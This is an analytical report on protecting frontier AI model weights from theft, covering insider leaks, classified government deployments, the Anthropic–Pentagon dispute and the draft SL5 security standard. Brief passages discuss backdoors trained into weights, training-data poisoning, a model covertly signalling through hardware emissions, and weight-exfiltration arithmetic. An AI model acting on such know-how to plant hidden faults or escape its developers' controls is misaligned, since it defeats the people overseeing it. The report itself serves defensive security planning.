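Snowden's downloads triggered no alert for unusual traffic, because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers. A fellow administrator noticed how much storage he was using and asked about it, but he gave an explanation that fitted his work. Engineers at an AI company who routinely copy model weights between clusters could disguise a theft in the same way.

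The clearance system had also missed warnings. Snowden had worked for the CIA, where a supervisor recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior in roughly seven months. The NSA approved him as a contractor in 2009 after checking the agencies' shared clearance database. An adverse entry appeared there afterward, but the NSA did not learn of it because the database's alerts did not work properly. In 2010 the CIA refused him access because of that entry, yet he was back at the NSA in 2012. The investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors and obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

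The committee found it unclear whether the NSA would have treated him differently if a better check had revealed the entry. It was more confident about technical measures, concluding that detecting misuse of the download tools, disabling removable drives for people who didn't need them and requiring two people for each transfer would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took.

The NSA drew up 40 security improvements after the leak. In August 2016 the Defense Department inspector general reported on seven of them that dealt with administrators and other users with special rights:

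| Improvement | Inspector general's finding |
|---|---|
| Divide administrators into tiers with different rights | Effective |
| Count the administrators and remove rights they didn't need | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partial; server racks stood unlocked at several sites |
| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partial; some high-risk users still lacked it |
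| Monitor privileged users' activity with software | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to transfer data on removable media | Not effective |

This was three years after the worst leak in the agency's history, and the agency had a large budget and strong reasons to act. An AI company should expect similar measures to take time and to meet resistance from staff whose work they slow down, though it has far fewer systems to protect.

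### What Teixeira's unit overlooked

Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman with a Top Secret clearance, did computer support for an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts. He posted classified information, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, to a Discord group. He was arrested in April 2023 and later pleaded guilty.

Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Air Force investigators found people in his unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action. The investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing it, but looking at material outside one's job is often the only sign colleagues can see before a leak.

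The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, removed the wing's commander, and took the intelligence group off its mission (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak*, 2023). An AI company can dismiss a manager who ignores a warning, but it has to rely on private vetting when it hires. Snowden and Teixeira had both passed government background investigations, and Snowden had also passed polygraph tests.

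Both men worked in computer support and had access to much more than their tasks required. Neither had to break into the network from outside, so its isolation did little to stop them from reading the material. An AI company that isolates its weights will also need to limit what its administrators can copy and make sure that no one person can copy the weights alone.

### Why the lack of known breaches proves little

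Nobody has publicly reported a breach of a classified cloud region, but there are several reasons to think such breaches usually wouldn't become public.

The government publishes little about security failures on classified systems, and often publishes it late. The inspector general's 2016 audit of the NSA was secret until June 2017, when the government released a redacted version after a records request (Government Executive, 2017). Even for unclassified systems, the Defense Department treats providers' security plans as proprietary. The escorts worked on such systems for nearly a decade before the public learned of the practice.

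The government may also be unaware of a theft. The public learned of Snowden's and Teixeira's leaks because the material appeared in newspapers and on Discord. Snowden's employer reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, 2013, the day the first article appeared. A spy who copied the same files for a foreign government would not have published them and might still have the job.

The absence of reported breaches is stronger evidence of security when breaches are more likely to become public. Let *b* be the probability, before considering the public record, that someone has breached a region, and *d* the probability that the public would have heard about such a breach by now. If there has been no report, the probability of a breach becomes *b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*). If *b* is 20 percent, the absence of reports would lower the probability to about 2 percent if nine in ten breaches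 became public, but only to about 18 percent if one in ten did.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the government can estimate *d* with much confidence. *d* is probably higher for a crude attack that disrupts many agencies than for a careful theft. The theft of model weights would be the careful kind, since a foreign intelligence service could run a copied model privately without ever revealing that it had one.

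## 2024 to 2026, frontier models enter classified regions

Since 2024 several AI developers have let the US government run their models on classified networks, so some valuable weights are already in the kind of region that might protect them. The developers did this to gain government customers, not to store the weights more safely. Companies and officials have described in some detail how these deployments protect the government's data, but they have published much less about who could copy the weights.

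### The first deployments

In May 2024 Microsoft made GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, available to US intelligence agencies in an isolated part of its government cloud. Microsoft described the model as static, meaning that it could read analysts' files but did not learn from them. Processing classified material therefore did not change the weights, which kept them separate from the government's secrets and prevented one analyst's secrets from appearing in an answer to another. OpenAI already relied on Microsoft to run its models in the commercial cloud, and this deployment extended that trust to a new environment.

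OpenAI took a larger step in January 2025, when it announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories were to share the machine on a classified network. Los Alamos has long experience guarding secrets, but it is a government laboratory running its own computer and, unlike a cloud company, has no commercial reason to please OpenAI. OpenAI said that some of its researchers with security clearances would help review how the laboratories used the model, so it could learn something about usage from them, within the limits of what they may repeat outside.

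More is public about Anthropic's deployment, because the company and the Defense Department later fought over it in court. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The military has also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Government users get Claude through other companies' platforms. For example, Palantir, a defense software company, included Claude in its Maven toolkit on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic therefore has to trust the platform company and the platform's host as well as the government.

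Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to behave as intended, runs software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful use, and makes users accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the military and can't directly see how the military uses the model. Both sides accepted these facts in court, which makes them better evidence than a company's description of its own product.

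DCSA, which clears contractors for the Defense Department, granted Anthropic a facility clearance at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting. But a clearance doesn't entitle a company to inspect the machines where its model runs.

In the table, the answers about copying are inferences from who administers the machines.

| Deployment | Where the weights are | Who could copy them | Who installs new versions | What the developer can see |
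|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for intelligence agencies, 2024 | Microsoft's isolated government cloud | Probably some of Microsoft's cleared administrators | Presumably Microsoft | Not public |
| OpenAI model at Los Alamos, 2025 | The laboratory's supercomputer | Probably some of the laboratory's administrators | Not public | Whatever its cleared researchers learn in reviews |
| Claude Gov, 2025 | Partner companies' platforms | Probably some administrators at the platform company or its host | Presumably the platform company or its host | Neither the military's use nor the risk scores |
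| Models under the May 2026 agreements | Secret and more highly classified networks | Depends on the host | Not public | Not public |

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements to put AI from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7".

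DISA's cloud guide stops at IL6, and Breaking Defense describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) instead reports that IL6 and IL7 only go up to Secret, which seems less likely because IL6 already covers Secret. Either way, a developer can look up the requirements for hosting an IL6 service, but not an IL7 one.

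Some of the eight companies had signed contracts while others were still settling the details, so the announcement did not mean that all their models were ready to use. The department gave no dates or prices. Google's long wait for authorization under its military cloud contract showed that an agreement can come well before a working service.

The companies also differ greatly in how much they would lose if their weights were stolen. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described them as a mix of open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies. Reflection makes open models, whose weights are meant for anyone to download, so theft hardly matters. Google can install its own models on its own isolated cloud system. OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models secret but runs them largely on other companies' machines, so it depends much more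 on the host.

### How the region treats a developer's weights

The government also makes and enforces the rules when a classified region holds a developer's weights, but the weights belong to the developer. The rules are meant to protect the government's data. The weights benefit from the same security controls, but the developer can't check those controls or ask for the monitoring records.

The developer still gains the region's isolation, guards and vetted staff without negotiating for them. A copy in a Secret region is probably safer from hacking and physical theft than a copy of the same model in an ordinary region. But the ordinary copies still exist, so the classified copy adds to the total risk, even if it adds little.

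That argument is weaker for a model that exists only in a classified version, because a thief can't get it outside the region. Claude Gov, for example, has fewer safeguards than the commercial Claude, and a thief might want it for that reason.

A developer also becomes less able to detect theft of its weights, because the region's logs belong to the government or the host and may be classified. The developer would learn that someone had copied the weights only if a person working inside the region noticed and had permission to tell one of the developer's cleared employees. Monitoring designed to catch analysts reading intelligence reports they aren't authorized to see might miss an administrator copying a model file.

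The government could also copy the weights itself. An agency that controls the machines could study the model or retrain it to refuse fewer requests, and the main barriers would be contracts and the law. There is no public evidence that an agency has done so. A developer that mainly fears foreign spies may accept this risk, but it is harder to accept for one that wants to limit how its own government uses the model, as Anthropic did.

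### The dispute over how the military could use Claude

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began talks with Anthropic about a new deployment of Claude. The department wanted Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against lethal autonomous warfare.

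Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also believed AI allows kinds of surveillance existing law was not written to address. The department thought a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's many other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it.

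In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. This argument would be very strong if Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It is weaker when the control is only contractual, because the company would first have to learn of a violation and then go to court. Still, commanders might reasonably not want to plan around a clause whose meaning the supplier could dispute.

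Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department and its partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

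Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

### What the courts decided

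The government at first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside national security systems. But by August 2026 nobody disputed that the company had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to "ensure the integrity of its models".

The isolation that keeps hackers away from the weights had therefore also kept the model's developer out. But the government is still running a model that it cannot fully inspect. A developer could in principle train a hidden fault into the weights before delivering them. Scanning the incoming file for ordinary malware would not reveal the fault, which could then do harm inside the classified region without any connection to the developer. The district court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would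 sabotage its model, but the general risk applies to every supplier.

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the challenges went to different courts. On August 27 the district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing the government and had failed to give the company a chance to respond before the penalties took effect.

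In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case about the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to spare one company financial harm by managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the designation.

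Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but objected to the use of a law that the company said was meant for intentional sabotage by hostile actors. On September 25, the court ruled against Anthropic two to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

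Even a complete victory would not let Anthropic see into the department's networks, because the cases concern whether the government may exclude the company.

### Replacing a model that is already inside

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's classified work with Claude had moved to other models. The work in Palantir's systems had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had run out on September 2, so the department was slightly late. Michael, who had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success, said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster.

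He also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model, regardless of its disagreement with Anthropic. Removing the model took more than six months even with a presidential order and a deadline, and the government meanwhile depended on a company it had declared a risk. The government may still want Anthropic's newest work. Breaking Defense cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. The district court noted that the government was still discussing collaboration on that model.

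The migration moved work off Claude but didn't necessarily delete the model's weights, which could remain on a server or in a backup. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department stop using the model, but Anthropic can't check for remaining copies itself. Someone with access would have to confirm that they were gone, and Anthropic could more easily get a contract requiring this before delivery than after a dispute.

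A developer has the most control before it hands over the weights, when it can choose which model to supply, how to train it and what to put in the contract. Afterward it can refuse to supply new versions, and a model without updates soon falls behind because AI advances quickly. But the threat of withholding updates is only effective against a customer that has no other supplier. Hegseth had other suppliers, and by May the department had agreements with eight companies.

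If a developer can't adjust the model after delivery, the customer has more reason to negotiate over its training. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, The Intercept, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

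### Claude in customers' own data centers

On December 2, 2026, Amazon and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centers for the first time. The service uses AWS AI Factories, in which the customer provides space and power while AWS installs and operates the computing equipment. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) lists a Turkish bank, Akbank, and two Brazilian companies, Forlex and Petrobras, among the interested organizations. This division of work resembles that of the CIA's first cloud, but here the machines also hold an AI developer's weights, and a foreign company may own the site.

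Amazon says Nitro v7, the latest version of its Nitro hardware, provides "Zero Operator Access" for the AI chips. The AWS product page promises that "no one, including AWS" can access a customer's sensitive AI workloads. This promise clearly covers customers' prompts to Claude and its answers. Amazon also says that model providers have no access to customers' content, and that neither the providers nor AWS use it to train models.

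Amazon is less explicit about the weights. It delivers Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that all Bedrock models run on software called Mantle. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that the parts of Mantle that handle weights also use attestation, in which the machine produces a cryptographically signed measurement of its software so that someone can check it is running the approved version. But the company's promise about access concerns customer data, which it says no operator from AWS, the customer or the model provider can reach.

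If AWS's operators cannot read a machine's memory, they cannot read model weights held there. The claimed protection for customers' data therefore probably also covers weights in use. The claim alone does not establish who can access stored copies of the weights, or who holds the encryption keys while AWS sends a new model to the site.

The customer may be a greater danger to the weights than Amazon's operators. AWS guards the buildings of its ordinary regions, but in an AI Factory the customer controls the building. A dishonest employee of the customer could have far more time near the hardware than an intruder would, and local police could seize the hardware. DISA's rule on American jurisdiction would exclude sites in Turkey or Brazil partly because of the risk of seizure. Encryption might make a seized machine useless, but that depends on how well Nitro withstands an attacker who can take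 it apart.

Anthropic appears to have considered this. Amazon says AWS meets security requirements that Anthropic set. According to the Ukrainian news report *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), Amazon also credits Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude to run on customers' premises. Keeping prompts private mainly benefits the bank, so Anthropic's requirements presumably included protection for its weights. Access to its more capable Fable models depends on the country, which could reflect a fear of theft, export rules or other concerns.

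*Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the offer, found no independent test of the zero-access claim, no information on who owns the weights in an AI Factory, and no suggestion that a customer could take them away. Customers and AWS can agree on the nationality and clearance of the staff who run the site, which controls who enters the server room but not who writes AWS's updates to Nitro.

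Restricting who operates a service also doesn't determine where the service sends data. When Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and the answers with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days for safety review. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* complained that this removed the reason for using a neutral intermediary. Anthropic had a reason for the requirement, since a developer that can't read prompts has trouble noticing misuse. Amazon's December statement that model providers have no access to customer content is hard to reconcile with the requirement, unless the terms have changed or differ in AI Factories.

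An AI Factory is also not air-gapped. Cornelißen reports that it connects to the AWS services a customer already uses, and that neither company describes running it without a network. But Verdict's *AWS introduces AI Factories for on-premises AI infrastructure* reports that AWS intends them to support government work at all classification levels. A classified version would need to cut the connection to AWS's commercial network. Its hardware protection would mean that Anthropic didn't have to rely only on administrators' good conduct, but Anthropic would need the government's permission to get the attestation results out and check them.

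## 2024 to 2026, what AI companies could build themselves

A developer that puts its weights in a classified region benefits from the region's protections but has little say in how they work. It could instead try to build similar protections around its own models. The most detailed public plan for this is the draft SL5 standard of March 2026, which describes a private counterpart to a classified region. A developer could carry out parts of the plan alone, but much of it needs help from the data center's owner or the maker of the AI chips. The draft also assumes that the protected models don't serve the public.

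### The attacker and the deadline

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should also stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and SL4 most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. The designers of an SL5 system should be able to argue credibly that it would stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve this, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

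Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 whose members include security staff from AI companies and data center operators. They assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of public research. The attackers spend years on the operation, have a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use access that their government has built up over decades.

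The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A company that met all the draft's requirements would still lack many of the ordinary controls that SL5 needs.

Even that date may be too late for the draft's main use case, a company that is close to automating AI research. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which hosts the effort, warns that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive after companies reach that point. Companies also had far to go when the work began. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving toward SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. This informal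 estimate is now more than a year old.

### A closed network with enclaves inside

The draft's outer zone is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system, where the company trains, studies and uses its protected models. The network can span several sites, including an office in a city like San Francisco, if every site follows the same rules and encrypted links connect them. A researcher in that office would work much like an intelligence analyst whose secure room has a line into the Top Secret region.

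The weight enclaves inside this network contain only the machines that train a model, run it or examine its internal workings. Other machines stay in the outer zone, where they can send the model questions and receive answers. Experiments that the models design and run also stay in the outer zone. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly.

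The company still has to bring in training data, code and documents from outside. Under the draft, these first go to a physically separate staging area, where software looks for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model and people review what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available method reliably catches such content from a sophisticated attacker. Classified regions have a similar weakness, because malicious software can enter through a one-way link. AI companies probably face a harder problem, since they import enormous amounts of text and a training document can be harmful without containing any code.

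Air gaps also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks detect about 300 unintended communications a year. RAND also cites a security company that counted 17 families of malware that used USB drives to reach isolated networks over 15 years. RAND recommends constantly testing the isolation by having harmless software inside the protected zone try to contact a machine on the internet. If the software succeeds, the security team knows the isolation has failed.

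A developer with its own data center can build both zones itself. A developer that rents machines needs the owner's cooperation, because the control plane and the owner's maintenance connections also have to move inside the boundary. RAND suspected that cloud companies' standard service could not provide even the isolation that SL4 requires, though a more specialized service, like the one the CIA bought, might.

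### How slow the way out has to be

Answers have to leave the enclave, and a thief could try to send the weights out by the same route. The draft therefore requires hardware that caps the total rate at which data can leave. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, because the weights are much larger than the answers.

For example, a two-terabyte model contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 185 days at one megabit per second.

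Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set its own limit, based on the size of its model and how long it wants a theft to take. For SL4, RAND suggested that the data leaving in a year should amount to only a small part of the size of the weights, such as 5 percent. For SL5, it suggested that no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave the isolated network by any means, including on drives and paper. The last column of the table assumes six bytes per English word, without compression.

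| Outbound limit | Time to remove two terabytes | Text the limit allows on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | About 2 million words per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | About 20,000 words per second |
| 50 gigabytes per month (RAND, SL5) | 40 months | About 3,200 words per second |
| 5 percent of the weights per year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | About 500 words per second |

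RAND's SL4 figure is stricter than its SL5 figure for a model of this size. The SL5 figure is a fixed amount, so it becomes the stricter one only for models larger than 12 terabytes. SL5 as a whole is still harder to meet, because it includes everything in SL4 and requires several people to approve anything that leaves. RAND said more research was needed to set the SL4 threshold.

A thief can shorten these times by storing each number in half a byte instead of two bytes. The file would be a quarter of the size, and 185 days would become about 46, but the model would lose some quality. The company can respond by lowering the limit on outbound data, but only if its own work needs to send little out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarizing results inside the enclave, or sending out only the model's answers and not its written reasoning. Anyone who reads that reasoning to check the model's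 behavior would then have to work inside the enclave.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with little loss of productivity, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's experience partly supports the first view. The protections it introduced in 2025 included limits on outbound traffic from its systems. Anthropic reports that setting these limits forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which also improved its ability to detect attacks. The limits were not yet low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before detection, though the company expected them to get there over time. Anthropic also designed these protections against attackers other than states, so they are not evidence about SL5.

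A developer can choose the limit on outgoing data and reduce how much its own software sends. If it rents the machines, the data center's owner has to let it install the hardware that enforces the limit, and the owner's staff must have no cable or management port that bypasses that hardware.

### Buildings, shielding and encrypted links

The draft places all this equipment in rooms that follow some of the SCIF rules. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind them. Nobody may bring in a phone or any other wireless device. A company worried only about theft of its weights and encryption keys can adopt fewer of the SCIF rules than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas.

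In its version of SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to that of the most tightly held intelligence but considers government accreditation unnecessary. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether approval by the company's own security officer gives meaningful assurance. A developer could at least hire an outside inspector. But the developer can't rebuild someone else's data center, so the owner has to agree to the security requirements before construction or accept an expensive conversion later.

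Shielding is meant to stop spies from working out what a machine is processing from the faint signals it emits. The draft requires shielded rooms with separate power conditioning. Machines in an enclave also need shielded racks that weaken signals between one kilohertz and ten gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding would also guard against an advanced model that learned to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

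The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels. A developer can buy the racks, but only the building's owner can connect them to the large amounts of power and cooling that AI chips need.

Links between sites run outside the guarded rooms, so the draft specifies two encryption devices in series on each link, from different manufacturers. If one device has a flaw or a hidden back door, the other still protects the traffic from someone tapping the line. The NSA applies the same "Rule of Two" when it allows commercial products to protect classified data. Enclave traffic that leaves the protected rooms must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit even if encrypted, which is stricter than the usual SCIF rule.

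A developer can buy the encryption devices and manage the keys itself, while the building's owner provides the conduit. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

### Approved code and inspected chips

Machines in an enclave run only software that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. Researchers may not run code interactively. The developer can impose this rule without outside help, but following it would take a lot of work. RAND warned that popular machine learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends on so many other packages. The developer would have to secure that software or write its own.

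The AI chips also have to check the signatures themselves, or an intruder who controls the surrounding server could feed them other code. Even signed operations that are harmless alone could leak the weights in combination. For example, if one operation copies a block of numbers and another writes results to memory that the server can read, an intruder could use them together to move the weights out piece by piece. The chip's built-in software could enforce an approved order of operations, but this would need the chip maker's involvement. The developer could instead join many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that these don't leak, which would be complicated but wouldn't require the chip maker.

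Before accepting a delivery of chips, the company tests a sample. For example, it checks that the server cannot read a chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. The draft also calls for physical inspections, which can include X-rays and electrical tests. These are good ways to find counterfeits and crude tampering, but they are less likely to find a small design change made at the factory. A back door of that kind could defeat every other safeguard on the chip, so the company has to rely on the chip maker's own security.

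An AI company has to approach the chip maker early, because security features need to be in the design before manufacturing starts. Only a few AI companies buy enough chips to have much influence on the design.

| Condition | What a developer can do alone | Whom it needs on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Decide what connects and test for leaks | The data center owner, to bring the control plane inside |
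| Weight enclaves | Separate the software that reads weights from everything else | The owner, for separate space and equipment |
| Outbound limit | Set the limit and reduce its own traffic | The owner, to install the hardware and close other routes |
| SCIF-style building | Write the requirements and pay for inspection | The owner |
| Shielding | Buy shielded racks | The owner, for power, cooling and shielded rooms |
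| Paired encryption devices | Buy them and hold the keys | The owner, for space and conduit |
| Approved code | Test and sign all software | The chip maker, so that the chips check signatures |
| Inspected hardware | Test samples and look for tampering | The chip maker, for secure design and production |

### Keeping the host out with hardware

Under all these conditions, the host's technicians still work next to the machines. The government investigates such people and gives them clearances. A private company can do its own vetting, for which the draft has a five-tier system, but it can find out much less than the government can. Confidential computing would reduce the need to trust the technicians.

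For model weights, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip. The chip uses it to sign a statement of its identity and the software it has started. This is the attestation that Amazon's Mantle also uses.
2. The developer checks the statement from a distance. If it is correct, the developer sends the weights in a form that only an approved chip can decrypt.
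3. The chip blocks the surrounding server from its protected memory and then decrypts the weights there.
4. It runs approved code and encrypts data again before passing it to the server or to other chips.

RAND adds that the approved code must be unable to output the weights or their key. Otherwise the hardware would protect a program that leaks them.

If confidential computing worked as intended, a technician with full control of the server would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next important step for weight security. In *AI Security Priorities*, a later group of more than 20 leaders and experts ranked it fourth in importance among the areas they considered.

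The technology is not ready for the attackers that the SL5 draft assumes. RAND called it immature for AI chips in 2024, and in 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps, including in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the AI chip. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not require trusting the main processor, but it is not a commercial product.

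The larger gap is physical attack, which commercial suppliers exclude from their threat models. Someone with enough time could attach a probe or swap a component, and a host's technicians are especially well placed to do this because their job involves opening machines and replacing parts. Today's hardware therefore protects better against the provider's remote administrators than against people in the building. The draft calls for tamper protection wherever a chip holds unencrypted data, possibly including a mechanism that erases the data when someone interferes. Until such chips exist, developers also need control over who has physical access to the machines.

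Confidential computing also makes the developer more dependent on the chip maker, which installs the keys and signs the built-in software. If the host designs the chips, as Amazon and Google do for some of those they rent out, the developer might exclude the host's technicians but would still have to trust its engineers.

It is disputed whether AI developers are already safe from the companies that host their weights. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's safety policy commits it to withstand corporate espionage teams at its hosts, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the company probably can't. The gap in physical protection makes this plausible, but the post is an outsider's judgment. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* withholds information about the company's current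 protections, partly to avoid helping attackers.

### Serving the public from behind an air gap

An AI company's customers, unlike the analysts who use a classified region, are outside the boundary, and any of them could be working for someone trying to steal the weights.

The draft resolves this by keeping customers out. The public cannot reach anything on its closed network, so a company could not sell access to a model from there. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models at all under SL5. RAND had judged in 2024 that existing products and methods could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against the most capable states.

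A company could limit how fast questions and answers travel to and from its model, but a limit low enough to protect the model by itself would also restrict how many customers it could serve. If the model writes 50 words per second for each customer, a limit of one megabit per second would serve about 400 people at a time. A limit of 100 megabits per second would serve about 40,000, but a thief who took over the whole link could remove a two-terabyte model in less than two days. Compressing the text would modestly increase the number of customers served. Monitoring might catch the thief, but the company would then be relying on detection rather than on the limit alone.

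Opening more sites doesn't solve the problem either. A thousand enclaves, each with its own copy of the model and a one-megabit limit, could together serve 400,000 people. But a thief who got into all of them through the same flaw could take a different piece from each and have the complete model in under five hours.

Customers also send material in, and the draft treats everything from outside as possibly hostile. It holds this material in the staging area until it passes screening, with people reviewing doubtful cases. A public service has to answer within seconds, so it would have to rely on the automatic screening that Thiergart and colleagues consider inadequate. A competitor could also collect many answers and use them to train an imitation of the model, though the imitation may fall short of the original. Any outbound limit loose enough for a useful service would also allow this.

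RAND proposed a way to serve the public at SL5. Banks and other organizations already use hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that hold an encryption key and use it on request without ever releasing it. RAND suggested a similar module that would hold an AI model's weights. It would accept questions and limited requests for further training, but its hardware would make it impossible to output the weights. The company would load the weights inside the isolated network, then ship the sealed module to an ordinary data center, where it could answer questions from the public.

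A tamper-proof module that holds the weights would suit an AI service much better than a copy of a classified region, because it protects the weights wherever they are and doesn't require customers to be inside the region. But RAND knew of no working example in 2024. A large model runs on many chips, so the modules would have to exchange data quickly without exposing it. Engineers would also need a safe way to copy weights to new modules when demand grew. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked such a module eighth in importance, as something still to develop. The module also wouldn't stop anyone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

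### Models that only the company uses

Thiergart and colleagues respond to the problem of serving the public by arguing that the models most worth protecting may not need to serve it. They expect leading models to become valuable mainly for research inside the company, including work on their successors. They note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. A company that used such a model only for its own research could keep the model and its users inside the boundary, much as an intelligence agency does.

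This is a good argument for models that a company hasn't released. It is weaker for a company that depends on income from selling access to its best model to pay for more chips. Such a company could sell a weaker model and keep the best one, but it would risk losing customers to a competitor that sold its best model. If it later served the protected model from ordinary data centers, a thief could attack those instead, so the enclave would have protected the model only between training and release. That could still be valuable if a few months' lead in automated research matters as much as the draft assumes.

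Working this way would slow some kinds of research more than others. Researchers who only query the model can run unreviewed code on a confined machine in the outer zone, but those who change the training process or read the model's internal calculations have to wait for their code to be tested and signed. The delay would affect safety researchers who study the inside of models as well as researchers trying to make models more capable.

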